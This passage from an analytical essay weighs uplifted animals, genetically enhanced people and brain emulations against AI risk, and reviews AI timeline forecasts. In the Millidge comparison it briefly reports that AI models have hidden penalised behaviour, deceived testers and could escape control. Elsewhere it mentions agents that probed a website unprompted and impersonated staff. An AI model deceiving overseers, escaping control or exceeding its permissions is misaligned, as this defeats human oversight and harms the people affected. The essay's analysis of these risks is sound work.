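The makes-no-difference view fits uplifted animals best, partly because AI will probably come first. Even if AI turned out to be harmless, these animals would add little risk, because they would be few, slow to multiply and dependent on people. Suppose, for illustration, that they have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity's control over its future within a century. If the risk from AI is 10%, they add 0.09 percentage points to the total, and if AI poses no risk, they add 0.1.

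The view that uplift adds to the risk would become more plausible over several centuries, or if a state gave uplifted animals control of its weapons. People would have a long time to notice either development. The view that uplift reduces the risk has the same timing problem as Gent's fear of competition, because Brin's dolphin critics might give excellent advice about advanced AI but would almost certainly arrive too late. The pain of the animals that would come first, which troubles Brin himself, is a stronger reason to hesitate over uplift.

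## People made more intelligent, and emulated human brains

Unlike uplifted animals, enhanced people would start with advantages such as speech, hands and parents who could teach them, so they could do much more to help or harm humanity's prospects. Supporters of human intelligence amplification mostly have in mind gains of 30 to 50 IQ points, enough to make an average person exceptionally gifted. They hope some of these people would work out how to make advanced AI safe.

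### From a blood sample to a gifted adult

The genetic route starts with a larger supply of eggs and sperm, because fertility treatment usually gives a couple only a few embryos to choose from. Laboratories can already turn blood or skin cells into stem cells, which can become almost any kind of cell. The next step is to turn the stem cells into eggs and sperm. Researchers made mouse eggs this way in 2016, and the resulting pups grew up healthy and had healthy pups.

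Nobody has finished the process in humans. Conception, a fertility company, reports in *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) that it has grown miniature ovaries from a blood sample, with early egg cells inside them. The cells had begun meiosis, the division that leaves an egg with one set of chromosomes instead of two. Langtree (2026) writes in *Conception Grows First Early Human Eggs From Stem Cells* that the biggest remaining step is to grow the eggs until a doctor could collect them, which the company has already done with donated human tissue.

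Research on making sperm has reached a similar point. Penn Today's *New Penn Vet research moves science closer to a solution* (2026) reports that a University of Pennsylvania team made early-stage human sperm cells from stem cells. The cells developed inside live mice, where some began meiosis but none matured fully, according to EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice*. Some people are already trying to commercialise the technique, but *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis* (Delange, 2026) argues that this is too early.

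A team in Oregon puts the nucleus of a skin cell into a donated egg instead of making eggs from stem cells. The stem cell researcher Katsuhiko Hayashi calls this method too inefficient and risky for clinics in Science News' *Scientists made human egg cells from skin cells*. The team expects to need at least another decade, according to Discover Magazine's *Turning Skin Cells Into Viable Human Eggs Could be a Milestone*. The method also uses up a donated egg each time, so it would not give parents a large supply of eggs.

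Parents can already pay to choose among embryos. According to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, the company Nucleus Genomics offers predictions for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and for traits including intelligence. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, reports that professional organisations have called such promises premature and reckless.

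The likely gain is fairly easy to estimate. IQ scores have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15 points. A genetic score adds up the small effects of many variants. If parents pick the embryo with the highest score, they can expect it to beat their average embryo by about

gain = m × 15 × √(v / 2)

Here v is the share of the variation in intelligence among unrelated people that the score captures through the genes themselves. The formula divides v by two because embryos with the same parents vary only about half as much as unrelated people. m is how many standard deviations the best of a group usually stands above the group's average. It is 1.54 for ten embryos, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

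| Embryos | Score captures 3% | Score captures 10% | Score captures 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 points | 5 points | 9 points |
| 100 | 5 points | 8 points | 15 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points | 11 points | 20 points |

The top row is consistent with *Embryo selection*, which calculated a gain of about 3 points with the best genetic score of 2016 and an upper limit of about 9 points. Nucleus's model projects a difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. If that is the gap between the highest and lowest embryos, choosing the highest would gain about 7 points over an average one.

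Critics doubt the accuracy of such predictions. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that early genetic studies tended to pick up variants that were simply common in well-off families. A score based on those variants can predict which of two strangers did better at school without predicting which of two siblings did, and embryo selection depends entirely on comparing siblings.

*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* argues that selecting for a trait of this kind has limited use. An unlimited supply of eggs would not change that by itself, because choosing from 1,000 embryos instead of ten only about doubles the gain.

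Supporters therefore want to repeat the selection. Scientists would take stem cells from the best embryo, turn them into new eggs or sperm, combine these with eggs or sperm from other selected embryos, and select again, without waiting for anyone to grow up. At 5 points a round, gaining 30 points would take at least six rounds, and probably more, because each round leaves less variation to choose from. *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, an FAQ that defends this route, also lists selecting whole chromosomes and editing genes repeatedly. Scientists editing stem cells could discard the ones that came out wrong, but they can't yet make many precise changes reliably.

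| Step | State in late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Make stem cells from blood or skin | Established | Little |
| Grow eggs | Early egg cells | Mature eggs and safety tests |
| Grow sperm | Early sperm cells, grown in mice | Mature sperm and safety tests |
| Choose among embryos | On sale | Agreement on how well it works for intelligence |
| Repeat the selection, or edit many genes | Not possible in people | Mature eggs and sperm, or reliable editing |
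| Grow up | About 20 years | There is no short cut |

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who writes as tsvibt, works on this route. In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he guesses that about $200 million to $1 billion could make strong genetic enhancement technically possible within five or ten years. If he is right and funding starts now, the first such children would turn 20 in the early to mid-2050s.

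### Adults instead of children

Treating adults would avoid the wait, but the FAQ gives several reasons to expect slow progress. There is no data on adult treatments comparable to the large collections of human genetic data, so a scientist might treat one volunteer, wait a year and have a single result, which the volunteer's practice at taking tests could easily distort. The skull and the blood-brain barrier make it hard to deliver cells, drugs or electrodes on a large scale. Adult brains have also lost many of their connections, much of their flexibility, and the process that helps a child's brain compensate for small changes.

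The genetic route also has a larger market than brain implants. The same laboratory methods would let parents lower their children's risk of disease, and more parents want that than want a genius.

These are good reasons to doubt that adult methods are close. But an adult method could take 25 years to develop and still produce its first highly intelligent people no later than the genetic route would on Benson-Tilsen's schedule.

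### What they might do about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue for enhancing human intelligence in *Why would making humans smarter help?*. They think alignment is solvable but beyond today's researchers, who can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only feels right. Alchemists had the same trouble when they tried to make gold, but they could keep trying for centuries, while a failed attempt to align a superintelligent AI might be the last. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people a step or two smarter than Einstein would notice their own wishful thinking and expect an idea to work only when it does.

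Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that such people would be much easier to trust than an AI, because they would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else, and the cleverest people alive today have ordinary social feelings. They do worry about a power grab, so they would start with visibly kind people, raise their intelligence slowly, and have them work in a well-designed institution.

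It is only moderately reassuring that enhanced people and emulations would have a familiar kind of brain. John von Neumann, like Einstein a common example of genius, was sociable and generous, but he also favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose enhancing human intelligence while frontier AI development is shut down. They think governments would have to shut it down first, because the researchers would need years or decades. They don't offer enhancement as a way to win a race against AI companies.

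Benson-Tilsen's case is more general. His reversal test, mentioned at the start, assumes that making everybody less intelligent would not lower the risk from AI. This is doubtful, because if people had been much less intelligent in 1940, they would probably never have built computers, and AI would pose no risk. The assumption is more plausible today, since AI models already exist and less intelligent people would have to manage them, but it is still too uncertain to settle the question.

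His argument about insight is better. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. It is also easier to build a nuclear pile that melts down than one that powers a city. People who don't care about the consequences can keep trying until something happens, while people who want a good outcome may get only one attempt. Extra intelligence should therefore help careful people more than reckless ones.

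He adds that a world with millions of geniuses curing diseases would have less reason to gamble on AGI. Very clever AI researchers might also see the danger sooner, and their warnings would be harder to dismiss. One commenter on the sequel is sceptical because he estimates that 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. Others in the discussion thought the number was too high and gave estimates from 1 to 7.5 million, but even the lowest would mean that many very clever people are not working on the problem.

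### How it could backfire

Benson-Tilsen wrote *HIA and X-risk part 2* to collect the best arguments against his view. He doubts many of them, but some give him pause. The most serious is that enhanced people could speed up AI research more than anyone could speed up its regulation.

He distinguishes "Red" research, which scales up existing methods, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas. Governments can find Red research by looking for data centres, chips and large electricity bills. Blue research needs only clever people and ordinary computers, so it is much harder to police. More intelligence would also speed up Blue research the most. Red research would benefit indirectly, because it has the money to hire the new geniuses.

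Regulation depends more on patience, because someone has to explain the danger to voters and politicians, most of whom would be unenhanced adults, and they need time to understand it. Companies would lobby against the rules, perhaps with enhanced lobbyists. Benson-Tilsen compares the result to tax evasion or film piracy, where people who break the rules can get ahead of those who enforce them.

Alignment might also gain less than other AI research from enhanced or emulated researchers. Developers can use today's models to test ideas for making AI more capable, and hundreds of teams can try different ideas at once. Many alignment problems may appear only in AI that doesn't exist yet. Progress on alignment also often consists of learning why an approach won't work, and each researcher has to understand that before starting on the next approach.

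Even if enhanced people sped up AI development and alignment research equally, that would not be enough if alignment is behind. Suppose that without enhancement, dangerous AI would arrive in 40 years and a solution to alignment in 60. If enhanced people start work in year 20 and speed up both equally, dangerous AI would still arrive first.

| What enhanced people change | Dangerous AI arrives | Alignment solved |
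|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 40 | Year 60 |
| Both kinds of research go twice as fast | Year 30 | Year 40 |
| AI research goes twice as fast, alignment four times | Year 30 | Year 30 |
| Alignment goes twice as fast, and a law holds AI research to its old pace | Year 40 | Year 40 |

*All figures are illustrations.*

In the second row, alignment still comes ten years too late, and the disaster happens ten years sooner. The last row shows why Yudkowsky and Soares want AI development to stop first.

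The argument from insight has a problem here too. Enhanced children can help only if AGI takes decades to arrive. If the delay is because researchers lack some important idea, then AI research needs brilliant people, and the enhanced children might supply the idea. If the delay is because governments have stopped AI development, the children are much more likely to help. So the case for enhancement is strongest if a ban can hold back Blue research too.

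A small number of enhanced people could make a difference, for better or worse. Suppose that 1% of babies gained 30 IQ points on average, and that scores followed the usual bell curve. About one in 44 of these children would score above 160, compared with one in 32,000 of the rest. The enhanced 1% would then make up nearly 90% of everyone scoring above 160, and the career choices of a few thousand of them could change the direction of a whole field.

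Benson-Tilsen also worries about who these people would be. Parents who ignored warnings about enhancement might raise children who ignored warnings about AI. A close-knit group of geniuses might share the same mistakes and persuade everyone else to trust them. Laboratories would also increase IQ, because they can measure it, but might not increase wisdom. He compares this to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

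He assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, partly because restricting it would be unfair and hard to enforce. But access may be unequal in the early years. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) describes some families already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't. If that continued, people left behind might resent the enhanced, and arguments about enhancement would draw society's attention away from AI.

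### Millidge's comparison with AI

The AI researcher Beren Millidge goes further, arguing in a November 2025 essay that enhanced people would be harder to align than AI. He sees them as a successor population, and thinks everyone else would soon depend on their ideas and decisions. They would have the familiar human drives for survival, enjoyment, power and status. Clever people can also plot for years while behaving perfectly, and power tends to make people worse.

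Millidge points out that developers can do many things to an AI that nobody can do to a person:

| What an overseer might want | With an AI | With an enhanced person |
|---|---|---|
| Read its thoughts | Partly possible, and the AI need not know | Barely possible, and the person would notice |
| Pause it or restore an earlier version | Easy, if the developer controls every copy | Impossible |
| Try out changes | Test them on many copies | Wait about 20 years for each generation |
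| Choose what it learns from | Largely possible | Only partly, and children often reject what adults teach |
| Repeat a success | Copy it | Start again with a different child |

He argues that if people can't align a mind they can inspect, pause and retrain, they have no hope of aligning one they can't do those things to. He asks what a government would do if 10% of a generation turned out to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over. He also doubts that humans have special access to good values, because the morals people most want an AI to have are largely cultural and language models can learn them from text.

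The advantages in Millidge's table are real, but they apply only to an AI that people still control. Restoring an earlier version doesn't recall a copy that has escaped or undo damage the copy has done to, say, a power grid. The tools can also give false reassurance, because AI models have sometimes learned to hide what developers penalise. Millidge acknowledges that an AI that seems to have reformed may have deceived its testers.

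Millidge counts variety among people against enhancement, because each child would need aligning separately, but variety is also a safeguard. A commenter on *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a reply to Millidge, thinks society could cope if 1% of enhanced people were psychopaths, because the others would deal with them. Among 10 million enhanced people, 100,000 would be dangerous, but they would face 9.9 million who were just as clever. By contrast, a flaw in an AI model may be present in every copy.

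The reply also argues that enhanced people would fit into existing families, schools and courts. They would need the same air and climate as everyone else, so they would have little reason to make the planet unlivable. They would also remain expensive to raise and feed, which would leave work for people of average ability. They would compete with other people for houses and farmland, but the extra pressure would be small because they would arrive one birth at a time, mostly in place of children their parents would have had anyway.

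There is a little evidence on whether intelligent people cooperate more. In a 2019 study by Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and groups with higher intelligence scores cooperated more when the game was likely to continue. That counts against the idea that intelligence makes people more ruthless. It is weaker evidence of how an intelligent group would treat outsiders, since the members of a cartel also cooperate with each other, at their customers' expense.

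The two sides are partly arguing about different levels of intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares call the differences small for "modestly smarter humans", while Millidge imagines IQs of 300 or more. An IQ that high has no clear meaning, because there is nobody to compare the person with, and Millidge warns that these extrapolations should be treated with some skepticism. The argument from familiar motives is convincing for someone as intelligent as Einstein, but it gets weaker as intelligence increases beyond his.

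### Ten million children a year

Millidge also estimates how large the enhanced population could become. He puts the cost of one child at about $100,000, roughly the price of fertility treatment and surrogacy today. Spending $1 trillion a year, about what the industry spends on AI data centres, would then produce

$1 trillion / $100,000 = 10 million children a year

He imagines these people earning a great deal and investing it in more people like themselves, so that their numbers grow faster and faster.

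The arithmetic is right, but the price leaves out the cost of raising and educating each child. If that added $300,000 per child, the same budget would cover only 2.5 million children a year. Investors would have spent $20 trillion before the oldest turned 20, and unlike a data centre, the enhanced adults would not belong to them and could choose their own careers. A government might still pay, in the hope of collecting taxes later, but it would need either artificial wombs or millions of surrogate mothers. According to Millidge, nobody has yet grown even an animal in an artificial womb from fertilisation to birth.

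He expects the technology to take 15 to 30 years to reach this scale. The children would then need about 20 years to grow up and more time to achieve anything, so he puts large effects at least 40 to 50 years away. Benson-Tilsen's figures imply 25 to 30 years, but for a small first group rather than a mass programme. The size of the group matters because alignment research might need only a few thousand exceptional people, while displacing everyone else would probably take millions. The first group could therefore help with alignment about 15 years before the main danger, provided it didn't spend that time building AGI.

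### Emulated brains

A brain emulation would combine a person's motives with the speed of software and the ability to be copied. Hardware would limit the number of emulations at first. The supply of AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000. But if that supply merely doubled every two years, it could run about 4 million by 2048, which is around the earliest date that Schons considers likely for a human emulation.

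In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes what might follow from brain emulation. Employers would copy the few hundred people who were best at their jobs, and competition between copies would push wages down to roughly the cost of running a copy. A typical emulation would think about 1,000 times as fast as a person, so it could fit a 40-year career into two weeks. The economy might double every month or so. Ordinary people could no longer earn a living by working, but those who owned shares or land could grow rich. Hanson expects the emulations to respect this property because their own economy would depend on the same property laws.

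People would have to keep nearly all their wealth invested to retain a large share of the economy. Suppose they own almost everything at the start and the economy doubles every month, but living expenses slow their own wealth to doubling every 1.1 months. After two years, their share would fall to about 22%. Anyone who began with no investments would depend on charity or the state. If a human court took a day to hear a case, an emulation would experience the wait as nearly three years, so emulations would probably set up faster courts among themselves.

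Human motives would offer less protection in this economy than they do in a family or a village. Employers would choose which humans to copy, and they would presumably prefer people who worked long hours without complaint. A million copies of one loyal employee would share the same blind spots, and whoever they were loyal to could become extremely powerful. An emulation would restore some of the tools Millidge values, because its owner could pause it or restore an earlier version. But if the emulation is conscious, restoring a version from a month ago would erase part of somebody's life.

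The philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), sees some attraction in emulations, since people might understand them better than an artificial mind and could hope that they kept human values. But he worries that research aimed at emulation might first reveal enough about the brain to build a new kind of AI that used some of the brain's methods without having human motives. He also worries that even if emulations came first, somebody would probably go on to build superintelligent AI, so humanity would face a second dangerous transition after surviving the first.

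Suppose that going straight to advanced AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, and that the arrival of emulations carries a 10% risk. By the earlier formula for combining risks, emulations make people safer only if they cut the later risk from AI to below about 22%. If there is also a one-in-three chance that emulation research leads to brain-inspired AI with a 40% risk, emulations have to cut the later risk to below about 17% in the remaining cases. That is possible, because fast emulations could do centuries of alignment research in a few months, but they could also do centuries of AI research in that time.

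Work on animal brains gives some idea of whether an emulation or a brain-inspired AI would come first. Scientists mapped nearly all the connections between the 302 neurons of a small roundworm in 1986, but they still can't reproduce all of the worm's behavior. In 2024 researchers published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a computer model using very simple artificial neurons. When they switched on the model's sugar-tasting neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons a real fly uses to start feeding. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems linked a fly brain model to a simulated body that could walk, groom itself and feed, though separate software controlled much of the leg movement.

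Mouse brains are much harder to emulate. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. The same year, a team using the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku simulated a whole mouse cortex of nearly 10 million neurons, but built the model from general data about mice rather than from one animal's brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

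The fly model shows that a wiring map and simple neurons can reproduce some behaviour. It doesn't contain what a particular fly has learned, which probably depends on the strength of each connection and on chemistry that the model leaves out. A human emulation would need all of that to remain the same person, but an AI developer could find useful techniques without it. Bostrom was therefore probably right that brain-inspired AI would come before a faithful emulation. The danger is smaller than it looked in 2014, however, because companies have since built very capable AI with little help from brain scans, and studying fly brains may not teach them much more.

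## What AI forecasts say and how much weight to give them

Because companies can build very capable AI without copying a brain, AGI could arrive long before the first enhanced children grow up. Some forecasters expect it within two years. Others think the pace of change will depend on how quickly offices, hospitals and governments adopt AI, however capable it becomes. The two groups disagree less than it seems, because the first is mostly forecasting AI's abilities and the second is mostly forecasting their use.

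### The latest dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, updated its forecasts on 10 November 2026. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is a little harder than AGI as defined here, because AGI only has to match people across nearly all cognitive work.

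Metaculus, a forecasting competition website, has a question about a much easier milestone, which it calls "weakly general" AI. To qualify, an AI has to pass for a person in a typed conversation, do well in an American school maths exam and play an old Atari game, among other things. An AI could do all of this and still be unable to run a shop.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected arrival |
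|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| About 1,700 people on Metaculus | December 2025 | "Weakly general" AI | October 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | 2026 | AGI | Perhaps within five years |

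The dates in the top two rows assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much. The AI Futures Project explained in August that it forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The group hopes development will be slower. In July it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The actual dates will depend partly on what governments and companies choose to do.

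The forecasts also change a lot. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the group's leaders, first postponed his date for AI that can code by itself, as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported. In early 2026 he moved it earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By November he expected a harder milestone, the superhuman researcher, in 2027. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but an irreversible decision shouldn't depend on the latest forecast.

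### How long a task AI can finish

Many of these forecasts draw on METR's tests of AI progress, which are described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do a task and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts the same task six times. Using results from over a hundred tasks, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

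GPT-5's time horizon, for example, was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40. Less than two months later, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and she already thought her forecast was much too low. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, METR reported in November that the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. If the doubling continued, the horizon would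 reach about ten work weeks by November 2027.

These estimates are less precise than they look. The 95% interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours with its older tasks. Its November update added longer and more open-ended tasks.

A horizon of a week also doesn't mean an AI can do a week of somebody's job. METR's tasks are mostly in software, have clear instructions, and can be checked automatically. METR compares the AI with a new hire who knows nothing about the project, since an experienced employee would often finish the same task much faster. It expects horizons in other kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, so an AI with a horizon of a week in programming might have one of a few minutes elsewhere. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to score philosophical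 arguments, the models did worse than people.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Gent qualified his 2018 premise about competition from AI with "if you believe the hype around AI". In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Todd (2026) has since compared forecasts with about 18 months of results. The forecasts included his own and those of superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting political events.

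| What they forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard maths test, by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem (over 1,000 AI researchers, in 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
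| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by now (most forecasters) | No | No |

In the top four rows, AI advanced faster than the forecasters expected, sometimes reaching a result decades early. The forecasts in the bottom two rows, which cover how much the economy uses AI, were much more accurate. The leaders of AI companies have products to sell, but their forecasts have been more accurate than their reputation suggests. Todd found that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

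AI models' test scores can rise quickly from a low start, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Todd admits that he used to misread low scores. If a model's score keeps doubling, it needs only six doublings to go from 1% to 64%, even though a model that scores 1% seems to have almost everything left to learn.

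Another test measured how hard a problem AI could solve without writing out its reasoning, with difficulty given as the time a person would need. Its designers predicted that AI would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, GPT-6 Astra is probably already between 15 and 40 minutes.

So Gent's condition holds for capability. A forecaster who believed the hype would have been more accurate than one who dismissed it. But the five misses are closer to one large mistake than to five separate ones. Todd explains that AI progress sped up in 2024, and that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Everyone who bet on a return to the old trend was wrong about maths, programming and revenue at once. If the trend slows, forecasters who expect it to continue could make the opposite mistake.

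*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a useful case because it made many detailed predictions and turned out slightly too fast. It described month by month how AI might come to automate its own research during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered that the single most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the scenario's pace. With more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to 75%, and in August the group's range was 70% to 90%. At 75%, progress by December 2026, 20 months after the scenario was published, would match what the scenario described for July 2026, 15 months after publication.

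The scenario's chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was close to what happened, but its chapter on the middle of the year, in which the Chinese government merged the country's AI projects, was not. The scenario also put its leading company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion, and one survey suggests it overestimated how much attention the public would pay to AI. It predicted AI's abilities better than people's reactions to them, and the risk of competition depends on both.

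### The case for rapid self-improvement

Lifland and colleagues changed their dates mainly because of a METR study of how much AI speeds up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks looking at Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article in Chinese, gives the main numbers. Before October 2025, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on an index that combines many tests. Since then they have gained about 29 points a year, 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before, the figure Lifland and colleagues use.

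Both inputs are uncertain. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions about how hard the tests are. With 1.1 and the same 80%, AI would be adding only 8%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

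Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the estimate into a date, and most of the resulting dates for a superhuman researcher fell between early 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is limited evidence because most of the methods rely on recent data from one company. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had estimated less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. To their credit, they published the miss, but a model that was this wrong in August could be wrong again, in either direction.

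Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that he is now much more confident that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence. That acceleration depends on a loop in which better AI does more research, which produces better AI.

Suppose a 10-point improvement leads to a further 7 points on the next turn of the loop, then 4.9, then 3.4. Each gain is 70% of the one before, so the total levels off at about 33 points. If each gain were 120% of the one before, the gains would keep growing. AI could therefore replace every human researcher without setting off an explosion, if each gain is sufficiently smaller than the one before.

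Computing power is the most plausible limit on AI progress, because researchers still have to test their ideas on chips. Davidson thinks the recent doubling of speed rules out the strongest versions of this argument, but that chips could still become the limit later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises METR's conclusion that no bottlenecks have been observed. That is evidence against a limit now, but chips would run short only once researchers had far more ideas to test than they do today.

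### The case that institutions set the pace

Three computer scientists published a different view on the same day as Lifland and colleagues' forecast. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of the transformation.

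Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but somebody still has to test them on patients, and trials take years because of regulation and the risk of harm. Kapoor and colleagues ask how to make trials quicker, perhaps by doing some of the testing on computers. They argue that this depends more on regulators and hospitals than on the next AI model.

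They also take self-improvement seriously, but see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results.

METR's findings at Anthropic don't refute this, because most of the tests in its index have clear goals and checkable results. METR's own tests of judgement support the same conclusion as the rejected papers. But open-ended ability might lag by only a year or two, and much AI research consists of changing something and checking whether a score goes up.

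The argument that institutions will slow AI down is stronger for some routes to power than for others. If AI gains influence because firms adopt it, unions, licensing boards and cautious managers would slow this down. AI that gained influence by breaking into computers would not need anyone's permission. Slow adoption in places like hospitals also does not delay AI research, which happens inside companies that have already reorganised around AI.

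In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor objected to treating AI as "akin to a separate species". They compared it with electricity and the internet, which changed the world and remained tools. This directly challenges the second-species argument. The comparison is convincing for AI that does what its users ask, but less so for the agents that probed Epoch's website without being told to and impersonated a member of staff.

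### Capability, use, power and motives

An AI's capability, deployment, power and motives are different things to forecast, and we can't infer the others from a forecast of one. For example, an AI might be capable of running a bank, but it is deployed only if a bank lets it do work such as approving loans. It has power if it controls money or decisions that nobody can easily take back. Its motives determine what it does with that power, such as lending to families or buying chips for itself.

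Which forecasts are relevant depends on the kind of agent being created. For uplifted chimpanzees, the main unknown is whether AI will have gained lasting power before they exist. For an AI agent that a company wants to release next month, the agent's motives and the power its users give it matter far more than the date of AGI. Enhanced people would arrive in the 2050s at the earliest, so their importance depends on whether human institutions will still exist for them to work in.

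AI forecasts are most reliable where they are least needed for judging the risk of competition with humanity. Forecasters have many scored predictions to learn from on capability, some on deployment, and almost none on power and motives, because nobody can look up on a fixed date whether an AI would give up control if asked. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. They may be right, but their record on benchmarks and revenue is little evidence either way. Equally, a superforecaster whose predictions about mathematics were wrong by decades might still be good at judging how governments will behave.

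It therefore seems reasonable to take the 2027 dates seriously as forecasts of when AI will do most AI research, but to give them much less weight as forecasts of when people would lose control.

### From dates to probabilities

"Probably 2027" doesn't tell us how likely it is that a slow newcomer will arrive before AGI does. For this we can use a hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard of AGI is h per year, then

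chance of no AGI within n years = (1 − h)^n

If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it has not arrived after 40 years is 0.95^40, or about 13%. Millidge expects enhanced people to have large effects after 40 to 50 years at the earliest, so on these figures AGI would probably arrive before those effects.

| Yearly hazard of AGI | None within 20 years | None within 40 years | None within 50 years |
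|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 45% | 36% |
| 5% | 36% | 13% | 8% |
| 10% | 12% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Equally likely to be 2% or 10% | 39% | 23% | 18% |

*Illustrations, assuming that the hazard stays the same every year.*

The bottom row is for somebody who gives equal weight to hazards of 2% and 10%. The correct result is 23%, the average of 45% for the 2% hazard and 1.5% for the 10% hazard. Averaging the hazards first, to get 6%, gives 0.94^40, or 8%, about a third of the correct answer.

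The two methods differ because using 6% throughout ignores the evidence from each year that passes without AGI. After ten such years, the probability that the low hazard is correct rises from 50% to 70%, and after 40 it is about 97%.

The same reasoning applies to anyone impressed by the forecasts for 2027. Suppose you are 80% sure that AGI will arrive within a few years, and think that if it doesn't, the chance is 2% a year. At 2% a year, the chance of no AGI within 40 years is 45%, so your overall chance is 20% of 45%, or 9%. All of that 9% comes from the possibility that the short forecasts are wrong. Moving the expected date from 2027 to 2031 would barely change it, but raising your confidence from 80% to 95% would reduce it to about 2%.

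A constant hazard, meaning the same chance each year that AGI arrives if it hasn't already, is a simplification. The real chance is probably highest while spending on chips is growing several-fold a year, and would fall if that growth ended without producing AGI. That would make a long wait more likely than under a constant hazard.

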